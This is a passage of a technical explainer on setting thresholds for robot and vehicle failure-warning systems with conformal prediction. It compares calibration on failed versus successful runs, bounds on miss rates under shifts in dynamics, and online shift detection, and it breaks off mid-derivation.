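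The comparison with standard classifiers better shows the value of reusing the failures. Feldman and colleagues trained random forests, support vector machines and neural networks on the same data, with and without extra weight for the rarer class. To control the miss rate, they had to hold out 10 of the 25 failures for calibration and train on the remaining 15. Calibrating on 10 failures can't guarantee a miss rate below 1/11, or 9.1%, whereas using all 25 can guarantee 3.8%. Full conformal prediction would avoid the split, but it would require training 26 new classifiers for every state the quadcopter visits.

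At the same miss rate, the nearest-neighbour system raised fewer false alarms than all of them except the random forest with class weights, which did about equally well. Feldman and colleagues don't claim that nearest neighbours will always perform best, but their system also has no settings to tune, and its alarm region has an explicit shape, so a controller can steer the robot around it.

### Flying through a gate by camera

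In the second set of tests, a neural network had to steer the quadcopter through a gate using camera images from a simulator that Feldman and colleagues had built from photographs of a real room. One of the researchers labeled failures by watching 200 simulated flights and stopping 45 that seemed unlikely to pass through the gate.

Two images of the same mistake can differ in thousands of pixels, so distances between raw images are a poor guide to danger. Feldman and colleagues first reduced each image of 50 by 50 pixels to 400 numbers. They fitted the reduction to safe flights only, or used a pretrained model, so it did not use the calibration failures. In each of 20 random splits, they calibrated on 30 failures and 100 safe flights and tested on the rest. The average miss rate was below the target with every reduction method. Each check took 0.4 to 24 milliseconds, fast enough to run during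 a flight.

Each split left only 15 failures for testing, so a single miss changed the measured rate by 6.7 percentage points. The labels came from one person who knew the project, so the results don't show how well the method would work with an inattentive labeller, or with several who disagree.

### Thirty real flights

An alarm is more useful if the robot can do something about it. Feldman and colleagues gave the quadcopter a backup mode that starts when its *planned* path enters the alarm region, and steers towards a recorded safe flight. In one set of 50 simulated runs with a 10% target, this cut the collision rate from 52% to 14%. If the only crashes were those without a warning, the rate should have been at most about 5.2%. Over 20 repetitions the crash rate was close to that figure on average, but it isn't guaranteed, because the backup can also crash. (Acting on alarms also changes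 which failures occur, which can invalidate the threshold.)

For the real flights, one of the researchers watched 100 simulated flights and flagged 52 in which the quadcopter flew too close to a table, through a ladder, or too near or under a gate. The researchers set epsilon to 9.6%, aiming for at most 5% of flights to be unsafe. The quadcopter then flew 30 times, five on each of six tasks with different starts and goals. It flew higher above the table, didn't get stuck near the gate and went around the ladder. In one example on Feldman and colleagues' project page, no warning occurred and the original controller flew the whole way.

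The danger measure generally stayed below the alarm level but, unlike in simulation, occasionally exceeded it. Feldman and colleagues attribute this to differences between the simulated and the real quadcopter, such as errors in estimating its position.

The flights show that a warning system calibrated in simulation can guide a real quadcopter, but they didn't measure its miss rate. The backup mode intervened before failures could happen, and the comparison flights with the original controller were simulated. Even if all 30 flights were safe, we could only conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 9.5% of such flights are unsafe, which would not confirm the 5% target.

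## Calibrating on successful runs bounds false alarms instead of misses

Feldman and colleagues needed a person to watch the quadcopter go wrong dozens of times before they could set a threshold. Many recent failure detectors for robot arms avoid this by using only successful runs. These robots follow policies that a neural network has learned from human demonstrations. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* gives two reasons for not using failed runs. Provoking failures can endanger the robot and its surroundings, and a policy can fail in too many ways for anyone to collect examples of each.

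The engineer can still set the threshold by ranking scores, but the guarantee now limits the share of successful runs with a false alarm to alpha and does not bound the miss rate.

### A threshold from 20 successful runs

In these detectors a *high* score means danger, or more exactly that something looks unusual compared with successful runs. The engineer sets the threshold as follows:

1. Record N successful rollouts that played no part in building the score.
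2. Compute the score at every time step, and keep only the highest score of each rollout.
3. Sort these N maxima and compute k = (N + 1)(1 − alpha), rounded up. The threshold is the k-th smallest maximum.
4. In service, raise an alarm as soon as the score exceeds the threshold.

A run sets off an alarm exactly when its maximum exceeds the threshold. By the rank argument, the maximum of a new successful run exceeds the threshold with probability at most alpha, however the time steps within a run depend on one another.

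Suppose a robot arm has placed a cup on a shelf 20 times, and the four highest maxima are 2.5, 2.7, 3.0 and 3.6. For a 5% limit, k is 20 and the threshold is 3.6. The next successful run causes a false alarm only if its maximum is the highest of the 21 runs, which has a probability of 4.8%. For a 10% limit, k is 19, the threshold is 3.0, and the probability of a false alarm is 9.5%.

A 5% limit requires at least 19 successes. With fewer, k is larger than N, and a detector of this kind can guarantee the limit only by never raising an alarm. The limit also holds only on average over calibration sets. With 20 successes and the threshold at the highest maximum, the detector has a 12% chance of interrupting more than 10% of successful runs. More successes reduce this risk, and they are usually easy to record.

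Leaving out the "+ 1" matters at these sample sizes. The plain 90th percentile of 20 maxima is the 18th-smallest, here 2.7, and a new success exceeds it with probability 3/21, or 14%. With 10 rollouts the probability is 2/11, or 18%. Software that interpolates between neighbouring ranks gives a slightly higher threshold and so fewer false alarms. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (Römer, Seeliger and colleagues, 2026) uses the plain percentile with 20 successes per task in simulation and 10 on a real robot. It calls this split conformal prediction, but its 10% limit is only approximate.

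*Robot-WATCHDOG*'s false-alarm limit is approximate for the same reason. *Robot-WATCHDOG* has a few tens of demonstrations left for setting the threshold. With 25, for example, a nominal 5% limit would allow false alarms in 7.7% of successful runs on average.

### Thresholds that change during a run

A constant threshold has to be above the highest score in nearly every successful run. Suppose the cup-placing robot's scores in successful runs peak around 3 when the gripper closes, but stay below 1 while the arm approaches the cup. A score of 2.5 during the approach is then a clear sign of trouble, but it triggers no warning because the threshold is 3.6.

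The simplest remedy is to compute a separate quantile for each time step. This limits false alarms at each step but not over a whole run, where they can accumulate.

A conformal band keeps the limit for whole runs. The engineer splits the successful rollouts into two groups and uses the first to compute the average score at each time step, mu(t), and a width s(t). The width can be constant, or larger at moments when successful runs differ a lot. For each rollout in the second group, the engineer then finds the largest value of

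(score at t − mu(t)) / s(t)

over the run. This is again one number per rollout, so the rank argument applies. If h is the corrected quantile of these numbers, the threshold at time t is mu(t) + h × s(t). The split uses up data, however. If 10 of the 20 successes go into each group, the lowest limit that the band can guarantee is 1/11, or 9.1%.

FIPER, the detector described in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, shows how much the choice of threshold matters. It combines two scores, each summed over the most recent time steps:

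- The first detects unfamiliar camera images. One neural network has fixed random weights, and a second learns to reproduce its outputs on images from successful runs. The two agree on familiar images and differ on new ones.
- The second detects indecision. The policy generates many possible next movements for the same image, and the score measures their entropy, a measure of how spread out they are. Unlike variance, entropy stays low when the policy has two clear options, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right.

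FIPER raises an alarm only when both scores exceed their thresholds. The researchers calibrated it on 50 successful rollouts for each of three simulated tasks, and on 10 for each of two real ones. They averaged the results over limits from 1% to 10%:

| Threshold | Limits false alarms per run? | Failures caught | False alarms | Average time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | yes | 59% | 13% | 45% |
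| Conformal band | yes | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Separate quantile at each step | no | 91% | 35% | 30% |

The last column counts only the failures that FIPER caught, and gives the time as a share of the maximum run length.

FIPER's main results use the separate quantiles, which its guarantee doesn't cover. The researchers chose this type of threshold and the number of time steps to sum over because the combination scored best on their test rollouts, which include failures, so an engineer with no failed rollouts to test on couldn't choose them this way.

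Even with the constant threshold and the band, the false alarm rate was two to three times the average limit of 5.5%. This is probably partly because the researchers deliberately changed many test runs, for instance by using blocks of a different size, so the successful ones were not exchangeable with the recorded successes. They also trained the image score on the same rollouts that set its threshold. They acknowledge that their proof requires separate data, but report that using the same data worked well. Also, 10 rollouts are too few for any limit below 9.1%.

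Requiring both scores to exceed their thresholds keeps the false-alarm bound at alpha, because both can't exceed their thresholds more often than one of them does. Raising an alarm when *either* score exceeds its threshold would double the bound to 2 alpha. With constant thresholds, this rule caught 93% of failures but also interrupted 57% of successful runs.

### Scores based on images, plans and disagreement

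FAIL-Detect, an earlier detector that Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, condenses what the policy sees and does into a single score and uses conformal prediction to set the threshold from successful runs. Xu and colleagues found one learned score, logpZO, particularly effective. It uses a neural network that learns to turn random noise into the image features of familiar situations. Run backwards, the network turns a familiar image into ordinary noise and an unfamiliar one into unusually large values. The score is the squared size of this output. Xu and colleagues report that FAIL-Detect detects failures more accurately and faster than earlier methods.

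*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) looks for inconsistent behaviour instead. Many policies plan a series of movements, carry out the first few and plan again, so consecutive plans overlap in time. Agia's detector, STAC, measures how much the plans differ where they overlap. Its threshold is set from the highest score in each successful rollout, as in the cup example, so its guarantee also limits false alarms. A robot can be stuck and still plan consistently, so Agia pairs STAC with a vision-language model that checks whether the task is progressing.

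STAC adds up its score over the run. In FIPER's tests, adding up scores this way improved accuracy but delayed the alarms considerably. The total was higher in failed runs mainly because they lasted longer, so such a score partly measures how long the run has lasted.

Römer and colleagues compare two versions of the same policy, each trained on the same data in a different random order. These policies produce a movement by starting from random noise and repeatedly adjusting it. The score is the squared difference between the two versions' adjustments at each step, with more weight on later steps. The two versions should agree where the training data determined what to do. Running the second version added 89 milliseconds to the 170 that the policy needed for each plan.

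They tested this disagreement score, STAC and logpZO on the same rollouts, with a nominal limit of 10% each time:

| Test | Score | Failures caught | False alarms | Average time of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated pushing, unchanged conditions | Disagreement | 38% | 11% | 41% |
| | STAC | 13% | 3% | 56% |
| | logpZO | about 19% | 13% | 23% |
| Simulated household tasks, changed conditions | Disagreement | 92% | 34% | 32% |
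| | STAC | 65% | 25% | 35% |
| | logpZO | 99% | 63% | 13% |
| Real robot, new objects in the background | Disagreement | 60% | 13% | 51% |
| | STAC | 4% | 17% | 89% |
| | logpZO | 90% | 51% | 14% |

Only the pushing test used the same conditions for calibration and testing, and its false-alarm rates were near or below 10%. In the household tasks, the researchers calibrated on ordinary scenes, then changed the camera position, lighting, background, object layout, sensor noise or the robot's starting position for testing. The robot still succeeded in about half of the runs, but logpZO raised an alarm in 63% of those successes. The limit on false alarms therefore covers only successes that resemble the ones used for calibration, and a detector calibrated in one kitchen may often interrupt a robot that is working well in another.

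On the real robot, STAC flagged a larger share of successes than of failures. An alarm that went off at random in 17% of runs would have caught four times as many failures. These comparisons may be unfair to the older methods, because Römer and colleagues ran them on policies they chose themselves and used STAC without the progress check. In FIPER's tests, STAC did well when a real robot pushed a chair. There, the average of its detection rate and the share of successes it did not flag was 88%, compared with 68% over all five tasks.

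*Robot-WATCHDOG* (October 2026) is designed for failures in which the robot moves normally but picks up the wrong object or puts it in the wrong place. It tracks the objects in the camera image. The better of its two scores combines each object's distance from the nearest path that the same kind of object took in a demonstration with a measure of whether pairs of objects move together as they usually do. The other score is the error of a neural network that predicts where the objects will go next. The method uses half of the demonstrations to build the score and the other half to calibrate a band of constant width.

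With the path-based score, the detector flagged 80% of the time steps that belonged to a failure and 12% of normal ones on a public benchmark. On two new tasks, it flagged 75% and 9%. With the prediction score, it flagged 33% and 6% on the benchmark, and 69% and 10% on the new tasks. These are rates per time step, so they can't be compared with rates per run, and they don't show when the first alarm came.

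They are also averages over limits that nominally allow a false alarm in 80% to 95% of *successful runs*. A robot that stopped at every alarm would be unusable at those limits. With the limit at 5%, the detectors flagged only 0.2% to 3% of normal time steps, and the path-based score worked best at limits between 5% and 15%.

### Meeting a 5% limit while missing most failures

A detector that never raises an alarm meets any limit on false alarms, just as one that always warns meets any limit on misses.

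A detector with a sensible score can do almost as badly. Suppose the cup-placing robot fails 100 times. In 20 of these runs it drops the cup, and the score always rises above the threshold of 3.6. In the other 80 it places the wrong cup on the shelf, but its movements are smooth and the images are familiar, so the scores are distributed as in successful runs. The detector catches all 20 dropped cups but only 4.8% of the wrong ones, or about 4. It misses 76% of the failures, even though its false-alarm rate is below 5%, as guaranteed.

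Recording more successful runs wouldn't help, because it would only give a more precise estimate of the threshold that 5% of successful runs exceed. Runs with the wrong cup would still score like successful ones. To catch them, the engineer has to either use a score that responds to the wrong cup, such as one that tracks objects, or accept more false alarms.

In the pushing test, for example, the disagreement score had a false-alarm rate of 11%, close to its nominal limit, but caught only 38% of failures. That was still the most of the three scores in the table. The policy failed in 80% of runs, so in 200 runs about 99 of the 160 failures would pass without an alarm.

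### Which runs to calibrate on

The two kinds of calibration are nearly mirror images. For a 5% target:

| | Calibration on failures | Calibration on successes |
|---|---|---|
| What it bounds, on average | failures without a warning | successful runs with an alarm |
| What it leaves open | false alarms | misses |
| Minimum data | 19 failures | 19 successes |
| With less data | always warns | never warns |
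| With a score made of noise | 95% false alarms | 95% misses |
| If a new type of failure appears | the bound may no longer hold | the bound still holds, but the failure may go unnoticed |

The choice of calibration data affects only the threshold, so an engineer can build a score entirely from successful runs, as in FIPER or FAIL-Detect, and still use recorded failures to set the threshold.

If a missed failure could injure someone, the engineer should calibrate on failures, even if this leads to many false alarms. Loosening a limit on false alarms doesn't turn it into a limit on misses. FIPER rightly treats alpha as a way to adjust sensitivity, since a larger alpha lowers the threshold and catches more failures, but nobody can tell how many more without failure data.

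Calibrating on successes is better when interruptions are very disruptive and a miss wastes little more than one attempt. For the robot arm of Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues, which resets after each alarm, false alarms were acceptable in at most about 3% of successful runs. Guaranteeing that limit on average takes 33 successes. The engineer may also have only successes, for example because the policy is new or fails only once in a thousand runs.

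Neither calibrating on successes nor calibrating on failures guarantees that the detector will catch a new type of failure, although unfamiliar failures are often given as a reason to calibrate on successes. A score for unusual images may respond to a failure that nobody has seen before, while a score based on distance to recorded failures may not, but this advantage comes from the score rather than from how the threshold is set.

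Failure data is also available more often than these papers suggest. The researchers needed failures to measure detection rates, and they had plenty. In the real-robot test by Römer and colleagues, 67 of 152 runs failed, an average of 22 per task. If the failures are spread evenly across tasks, that is enough to calibrate each task for an average miss rate of 5%, though the researchers would need to record more failures for testing.

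### What 10 to 30 recorded failures would add

Ten failed runs are enough to expose a bad detector. The engineer keeps the threshold calibrated on successful runs, replays the failed runs and counts the alarms. The cup detector, which misses 76% of failures, would catch five or more of ten only about 6% of the time. If a detector misses six of ten, the engineer can be 95% confident that its miss rate is above 30%.

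Showing that a detector is good takes more failures. If it catches all 10 failures in a test, its miss rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. This upper bound falls to 14% if it catches 20 out of 20, and to 9.5% if it catches 30 out of 30.

The engineer can compute a second threshold from the failed runs. For each one, the engineer finds the highest score up to the last moment when an alarm would still be useful. The threshold is the lowest of these maxima, which is the cautious choice because high scores now mean danger. By the direct rule, raising an alarm whenever the score reaches this threshold keeps the average miss rate at or below 9.1% with 10 failed runs and 3.2% with 30.

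Comparing the two thresholds shows whether the score is good enough to meet both targets. Suppose the lowest maximum score among 10 failures of the cup-placing robot is 1.3, and 17 of the 20 successful runs also reached 1.3. A threshold of 1.3 would bound the miss rate but interrupt most successful runs, so the engineer needs a better score. If the lowest maximum were 4.0, any threshold between 3.6 and 4.0 would separate all the recorded failures from the successes. That is encouraging, but picking a threshold after seeing that the groups don't overlap doesn't strictly guarantee both limits at once. To guarantee both, the engineer would need a procedure such as Learn then Test, which Podolinsky and colleagues used, and would probably need more than 30 failures.

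## What a change in the environment's dynamics does to the miss rate

All these thresholds assume that new runs will resemble the recorded ones, but roads freeze, motors wear out and other drivers change their habits. When a system is calibrated on failures, its threshold depends on the predicted safety scores of the recorded failures, and it misses a new failure only if that failure's score is above the threshold. The bound on the miss rate therefore holds as long as the distribution of failures' scores stays the same, even if everything else changes.

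### Changes that leave the miss rate alone

A change in the dynamics can make failures more or less frequent. Suppose 600 of 10,000 driving situations would end in failure instead of 200, but the kinds of failure stay the same. A system with a 5% miss rate still catches 95% of failures, although it now misses 30 instead of 10. If its false-alarm rate is 1%, the share of its warnings that are correct rises from 66% to 86%.

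Luo and colleagues call this a label frequency shift. In their nuScenes test, deleting safe trajectories did not qualitatively change either error rate. The result could hardly have been different, because Algorithm 1 does not use those trajectories. The test also changed only the proportion of failures, whereas on a real road, whatever makes failures more frequent will often change what they look like too.

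Changes confined to safe situations don't affect the miss rate either, although they can cause more false alarms.

### Changes that raise it

Suppose the driver alert's prediction model assumes that cars brake as on dry asphalt, with a friction coefficient of 0.7. The car is travelling at 10 metres per second towards a stationary car 20 metres ahead. The model predicts that the moving car can stop within 7.3 metres, leaving a gap of 12.7 metres. This is above the 11-metre threshold, so the system gives no warning. But on ice, with a friction coefficient of 0.1, the car needs 51 metres to stop, so it hits the other car at almost 8 metres per second. The same situation would have ended safely on a dry road, so the calibration failures included nothing like it.

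If the car measured the grip of the road and passed it to the model, the predicted gap would shrink to zero and the system would warn. A change in the dynamics is harmful when the predictions don't account for it and become too optimistic. If they become too pessimistic, the miss rate usually falls. For example, if the car had better brakes that the model didn't account for, only situations with very low predicted distances would still end in failure, and the system would warn in nearly all of them at the old threshold.

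New kinds of failure are harder to reason about, because the calibration data contain no information about how they will score. The robot's own behaviour can create them. Feldman and colleagues made their simulated quadcopter's planner avoid the alarm region at all times, instead of switching to the backup mode after an alarm. The quadcopter crashed in 32% of 50 runs, compared with 14% for the backup mode, and the crashes were concentrated near the corners of obstacles. They had calibrated the region to contain at least 90% of crash states on average. But the planner now kept the quadcopter out of the region, so practically all of the remaining crashes happened outside it, where the system gives no warning.

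### How far the miss rate can rise

Suppose failure scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is at the 95th percentile, 1.645 above the mean. If new dynamics raise the score of every failure by 0.5, the threshold is 1.145 above the new mean, and the system misses 12.6% of failures. If they raise the scores by 1, it misses 26%.

For other shifts, the total variation distance gives an upper limit. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. Call it d, and apply it to the old and new distributions of failure scores:

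1. For a given threshold, "the score is above the threshold" is an event. Its probability under the new distribution is at most d higher than under the old one.
2. This is true of every threshold that the engineer might have ended up with, so it is also true on average over calibration sets.
3. The average miss rate was at most epsilon before the change, so afterwards it is at most epsilon + d.

The argument assumes that the new failure is independent of the recorded ones. It also holds for the per-system guarantee, because step 1 applies to the one threshold in use.

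For two bell curves of equal width whose centres are s standard deviations apart, d is 2Φ(s/2) − 1, where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. In the example, d is 0.20 for a rise of 0.5 and 0.38 for a rise of 1, so the bounds are 25% and 43%. The actual miss rates are much lower because many scores rise but stay below the threshold. The bound is nearly exact if a fifth of failures are replaced by a new kind that always scores far above the threshold. Then d is 0.2, and the miss rate is 0.8 × 5% + 20%, or 24%, compared with a bound of 25%.

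Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, prove a more general bound. They compare the sequence of all M + 1 scores with the same sequence after the new score has swapped places with the i-th recorded one. If d_i is the total variation distance between the distributions of these two sequences, then

average miss rate ≤ epsilon + (d_1 + … + d_M) / (M + 1)

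For independent scores, d_i is at most 2d − d². With 19 recorded failures and a d of 0.20, the general bound therefore allows a miss rate of up to 39%, while the direct argument limits it to 25%. But the general bound also holds when the scores depend on one another, or when the recorded failures come from several distributions, for example because the tyres wore down during data collection.

Feldman and colleagues apply this bound to their own warning system, though their published inequality is reversed, apparently because of a misprint. The direct argument also works for their system, and it gives a smaller upper bound on the miss rate unless d is close to 1. The alarm region is fixed once the engineer has recorded the failures, so the argument applies to the event that a new failure falls outside the region, as it does to any other event.

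Barber and colleagues also note that the distance between two distributions of scores is never larger than the distance between the distributions of the full data, and can be much smaller. Snow changes nearly every pixel of a camera image, but if the predicted distances of failures keep their distribution, d is zero. An engineer can therefore make a system more robust by leaving information out of the score. Feldman and colleagues describe a score that uses only the robot's position, so changes in its velocity don't affect the score. But if velocity helped distinguish failures from safe states, leaving it out will cause more false alarms.

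### When only the mix of failures changes

Feldman and colleagues prove that if the kinds of failure stay the same and only their proportions change, d is at most half the sum of the absolute changes in the proportions. For example, if one kind goes from 25% to 40% of failures and the other from 75% to 60%, d is at most 0.15.

They tested this with the simulated quadcopter, which can hit pillars in the upper or lower half of a room. They varied how often flights started in each half, which changed how often crashes involved the upper pillars. They calibrated on 25 crashes with a target miss rate of 5%, using data in which 0%, 25% or 50% of flights started in the upper half. They then measured the miss rate on five mixtures of upper-half and lower-half starts, with 100 test flights and ten repetitions of the calibration. When the calibration data included flights from both halves, the miss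 rate stayed near 5% on all five mixtures. With no upper-half flights in the calibration data, the miss rate rose steeply as those flights became more common in testing, and came fairly close to the theoretical bound.

Total variation doesn't explain why the mixed calibration data worked so well. If the upper pillars cause a quarter of the calibration crashes and then all of the new ones, d could be as high as 0.75, which allows a miss rate of 80%. A simpler calculation gives a much lower limit. If the system misses at most 5% of all failures on average, and a quarter of them involve the upper pillars, it can miss at most 20% of those, because a quarter of 20% is 5%. In general, the new miss rate is at most epsilon times the largest factor by which the share of any kind of failure has grown. For a kind that was absent from the calibration data, this factor is infinite.

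Test crews should therefore try to record at least a few failures of every kind they can think of, even if they can't predict how common each kind will be.

### Reweighting the recorded failures

An engineer who knows how the conditions will differ can give some recorded failures more weight than others. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019), by Tibshirani and colleagues, weights each recorded score by a likelihood ratio, which is how much more common its input is in the new conditions than in the old ones. The method assumes covariate shift, meaning that the frequency of the inputs X changes but the distribution of outcomes for any given input stays the same.

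For a warning system, the p-value of a new prediction becomes

p = (weight of recorded scores at or above the new one + weight of the new one) / (weight of all recorded scores + weight of the new one)

and the system stays silent when p is at most epsilon. With equal weights, this is the direct rule.

The engineer can find the weights from ordinary driving in the new conditions, without any new failures. Under covariate shift, a given input is as likely to end in failure as before, so the likelihood ratio among failures equals the ratio among all situations times a constant, which cancels in p.

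But reweighting increases the number of recorded failures the system needs. Suppose that 30 of 40 recorded failures happened by day and 10 at night, and that a change in working hours will reverse these proportions. Each night failure now has a weight of 3 and each day failure a weight of 1/3, so the recorded failures have a total weight of 40. For a new situation at night, p is at least 3/43, or about 7%. At a 5% target, the system therefore warns in every situation at night, although 40 failures would be more than enough without reweighting.

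*Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) mentions a common rule of thumb for this loss, the effective sample size, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it is 17, below the minimum of 19. The paper also warns that the error rate varies more between calibration sets.

Guarantees for a single calibrated system can weaken even more, at least with crude bounds. In an example from *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026), one kind of input becomes about 21 times as common, while the likelihood ratio for everything else is about 0.99. A bound that scales with the largest ratio effectively shrinks the calibration set by a factor of 21, so 1,239 failures would count as only 59. Yet these ratios imply that this kind of input makes up only about 1% of the new cases. The total variation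 distance is also about 0.01, so ignoring the change would raise the average miss rate by at most about one percentage point.

Reweighting also can't make up for missing data. It requires that every kind of input in the new conditions could also have occurred in the calibration data, as *KMM-CP* (2026) states.

The more basic problem is that a change in the dynamics violates the assumption of covariate shift. On ice, the same positions and speeds lead to different outcomes. If the car's observations look the same as before, every weight is 1 and the threshold doesn't move, so the miss rate rises to 13% or 26%, just as it would without reweighting. Reweighting can help only if the observations include the cause of the change, such as a measurement of the road's grip, and some of the recorded failures happened on ice. In that case, winter only makes icy inputs more common, which is a covariate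 shift.

Barber and colleagues note that with wrong weights, the reweighted method has no guarantee even if nothing has changed and the data are exchangeable. In their own method, the engineer fixes the weights in advance, for instance by giving older data less weight, and the guarantee remains exact for exchangeable data. But giving recent failures more weight helps only after some failures have occurred in the new conditions.

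### Thresholds for the worst case

An engineer can assume a limit on the size of the shift, instead of estimating the shift, and choose a threshold that works for every shift within that limit. Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues prefer this approach in *Robust Validation* (2020). They argue that likelihood ratios are hard to estimate when inputs have many dimensions, and that a pure covariate shift is no more plausible in practice than other kinds of shift.

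With a limit on the total variation distance, the calculation is simple. The miss rate rises by at most d, so the engineer subtracts d from the target before calibrating. For a final miss rate of at most 5%:

| Allowed shift d | Calibrate at | Failures needed, average guarantee | Failures needed, per-system guarantee (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 0.01 | 4% | 24 | 74 |
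| 0.02 | 3% | 33 | 99 |
| 0.03 | 2% | 49 | 149 |
| 0.04 | 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.05 or more | not possible | always warns | always warns |

Allowing for a shift of 0.03 thus raises the minimum number of failures from 19 to 49. The threshold is then the highest of 49 scores instead of 19, so there will usually be more false alarms even if the shift never happens.

A rise of 0.5 in the bell-curve example gives a d of 0.20, which is too large for this method to protect against at a 5% target. The limit on d has to account for much worse shifts with the same d, such as one in which a fifth of all failures jump far above the threshold.

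Cauchois and colleagues measure shifts in other ways, which restrict such jumps. They prove that the worst-case threshold is always an ordinary threshold calibrated at a stricter level. The level depends on the target and on the type and size of the allowed shift, but not on the distribution of the scores. (Their theorem doesn't cover total variation, but the bound derived above does.) One of their measures is based on the chi-squared divergence, the average of (ratio − 1)² over the old distribution, where the ratio compares the new density of a score with the old one. If this divergence is c and the old miss rate is m, the new miss rate is at most

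m + √( c × m × (1 − m) )

In the bell-curve example, c is 0.28 for a rise of 0.5, which gives a limit of 16.6% for a system that used to miss 5%. This is much closer to the actual 12.6% than the 25% limit from total variation. To stay within 5% after any shift of this size, the engineer has to calibrate at 0.67%, which takes 150 failures.

A limit on how far individual scores can move is the cheapest in data. Suppose the engineer is sure that the new dynamics raise no failure's score by more than r. A new failure can then score above the old threshold plus r only if its old score would have been above the old threshold. Adding r to the threshold therefore keeps the miss rate at or below 5%, and 19 failures are still enough. For the same rise of 0.5, the three assumptions compare as follows:

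| Assumption | What the engineer does | Failures needed |
|---|---|---|
| No score rises by more than 0.5 | calibrates at 5%, then adds 0.5 to the threshold | 19 |
| Chi-squared divergence is at most 0.28 | calibrates at 0.67% | 150 |
| Total variation distance is at most 0.20 | always warns | – |

The higher threshold still causes more false alarms. If safe situations score four standard deviations above failures on average, as in an earlier example, and their scores don't change, adding 0.5 to the threshold raises the false-alarm rate from 0.9% to 3.2%. On ice, r would be far too large to be useful. At 10 metres per second, the model underestimates the stopping distance by 44 metres, and raising the threshold by that much would trigger a warning for almost any car ahead.

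All three methods require a limit on the shift, which the old data can't supply. Cauchois and colleagues offer ways to estimate a plausible amount of shift but call their approach heuristic. They cite researchers who rebuilt the test sets of two well-known image recognition benchmarks. Although the researchers followed the original procedures, published models made 50% to 100% more errors on the new images. If a warning system's misses rose in the same proportion, a 5% miss rate would become 7.5% to 10%.

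Luo and colleagues suggest collecting new failures after a shift. They consider this practical because about 50 failures were enough in most of their experiments. In the meantime, the old threshold stays in use, and its miss rate is unknown.

### Experiments with changed dynamics

In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) changed how other road users move in a simulation. A vehicle drives along a two-lane corridor with two other road users, one coming towards it in its own lane. A planner predicts their paths and draws a region around each prediction. Conformal calibration sets the size of the regions so that the true paths stay inside them for the whole run with 90% probability.

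For calibration, the obstacles moved at speeds between 0.5 and 1.0. For testing, Rahaman and colleagues raised this range to between 0.55 and 1.05 and created ten environments, in each of which the obstacles' goals lay 0.03 units further to the side than in the one before. They compared four ways of setting the size of the regions:

- With calibration data from a single environment, safety violations were frequent when the vehicle planned its whole path at the start.
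- With synthetic data for the current environment, there were still violations. To produce these data, the vehicle briefly measured how fast the obstacles moved sideways, and a generative model then simulated the prediction errors to expect at that speed.
- With the same synthetic data and an extra margin for the generative model's own errors, the regions met the 90% target in all ten environments and the vehicle was almost always safe. This was true for both ways of computing the margin that they tried.

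Replanning at every step reduced collisions even where the regions no longer contained the true paths as often as they should. A low collision rate therefore doesn't prove that the calibration is still valid.

The generative model had learned from five of the ten environments, and the other five lay next to or between those. The method also needs the vehicle to observe a quantity that reveals the change. Sideways speed does this here by design, but a car on invisible ice would have no such clue before it brakes.

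Another approach is to vary the dynamics while collecting the data. A humanoid robot falls over if it cuts its power in an emergency, so it has to switch to a controller that brings it to a stable standing position. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on simulated stops to estimate, from the robot's current state, the probability that such a stop would succeed. The robot stops early when this probability gets too low. Because friction, motor behaviour and delays in a simulator can differ from those of the real robot, they started the simulated stops from states logged on the real robot and randomly varied the simulator's physical parameters. They also used the network on a real humanoid. The threshold for stopping has no conformal guarantee, but a team that calibrates on simulated failures could vary the friction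 in the same way, so that the calibration data include failures on slippery floors.

Neither group measured how a change in the dynamics affects the miss rate of a system calibrated on failures. Feldman and colleagues measured miss rates after a shift in the room with the pillars, but they changed where the flights started, not how the quadcopter flew. They argue correctly that a shift matters only through its effect on the distribution of failures, but an engineer can't predict from this how much a worn motor or a wet floor will change that distribution.

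An engineer with a good simulator can estimate the new miss rate before deployment by lowering the simulated friction to imitate ice, recording new failures and counting how many the old threshold misses. If it misses 8 out of 60, the estimated miss rate is 13%, and with 95% confidence the true rate is above 6.8%. The engineer doesn't have to assume anything about the type or size of the shift, only that the simulated ice behaves like real ice.

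## Detecting a shift online from how recent inputs look

Simulation helps only with changes the engineer thought of, such as ice. A deployed warning system must also detect changes that nobody planned for. Failures are too rare to reveal these quickly, but inputs are plentiful because a robot records them on every run. Luo, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction*, train a small neural network to predict which of two recordings is newer. The network is right half the time if nothing has changed, so much higher accuracy means that recent recordings differ from old ones.

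### Guessing which episode is newer

Recency prediction treats each complete run, such as one taxi run by an aircraft, as a single data point called an episode. Images from the same run resemble each other, so in the taxiing tests Luo, Sinha and colleagues drew one image at random from each run. The procedure is:

1. Split the past episodes into three sets. Hold back a random selection, and divide the rest into an older set and a more recent set.
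2. Train the network on pairs, with one episode from the older set and one from the more recent set, in random order. The recording times supply the right answers, so nobody has to label anything.
3. When a new episode arrives, pair it with a randomly chosen held-back episode, shuffle the two, and let the network guess which is new.
4. Multiply a running total, which starts at 1, by 1.46 if the guess is right and by 0.54 if it is wrong. Raise an alarm when the total reaches 100.
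5. Add the new episode to the more recent set, train the network a little further, and wait for the next episode.

Step 5 lets the network learn to recognise a change that did not appear in the past data. In the taxiing tests, each update took less than two seconds on a laptop.

If the new episode and the held-back one come from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the new one. The network picks the same episode regardless of which is new, so it is right with probability one half, however good or bad it is. A bad network only makes shifts harder to detect.

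### How fast the total grows

The running total is a test martingale, which means that it doesn't grow on average while nothing has shifted. After n episodes with S right guesses, it equals

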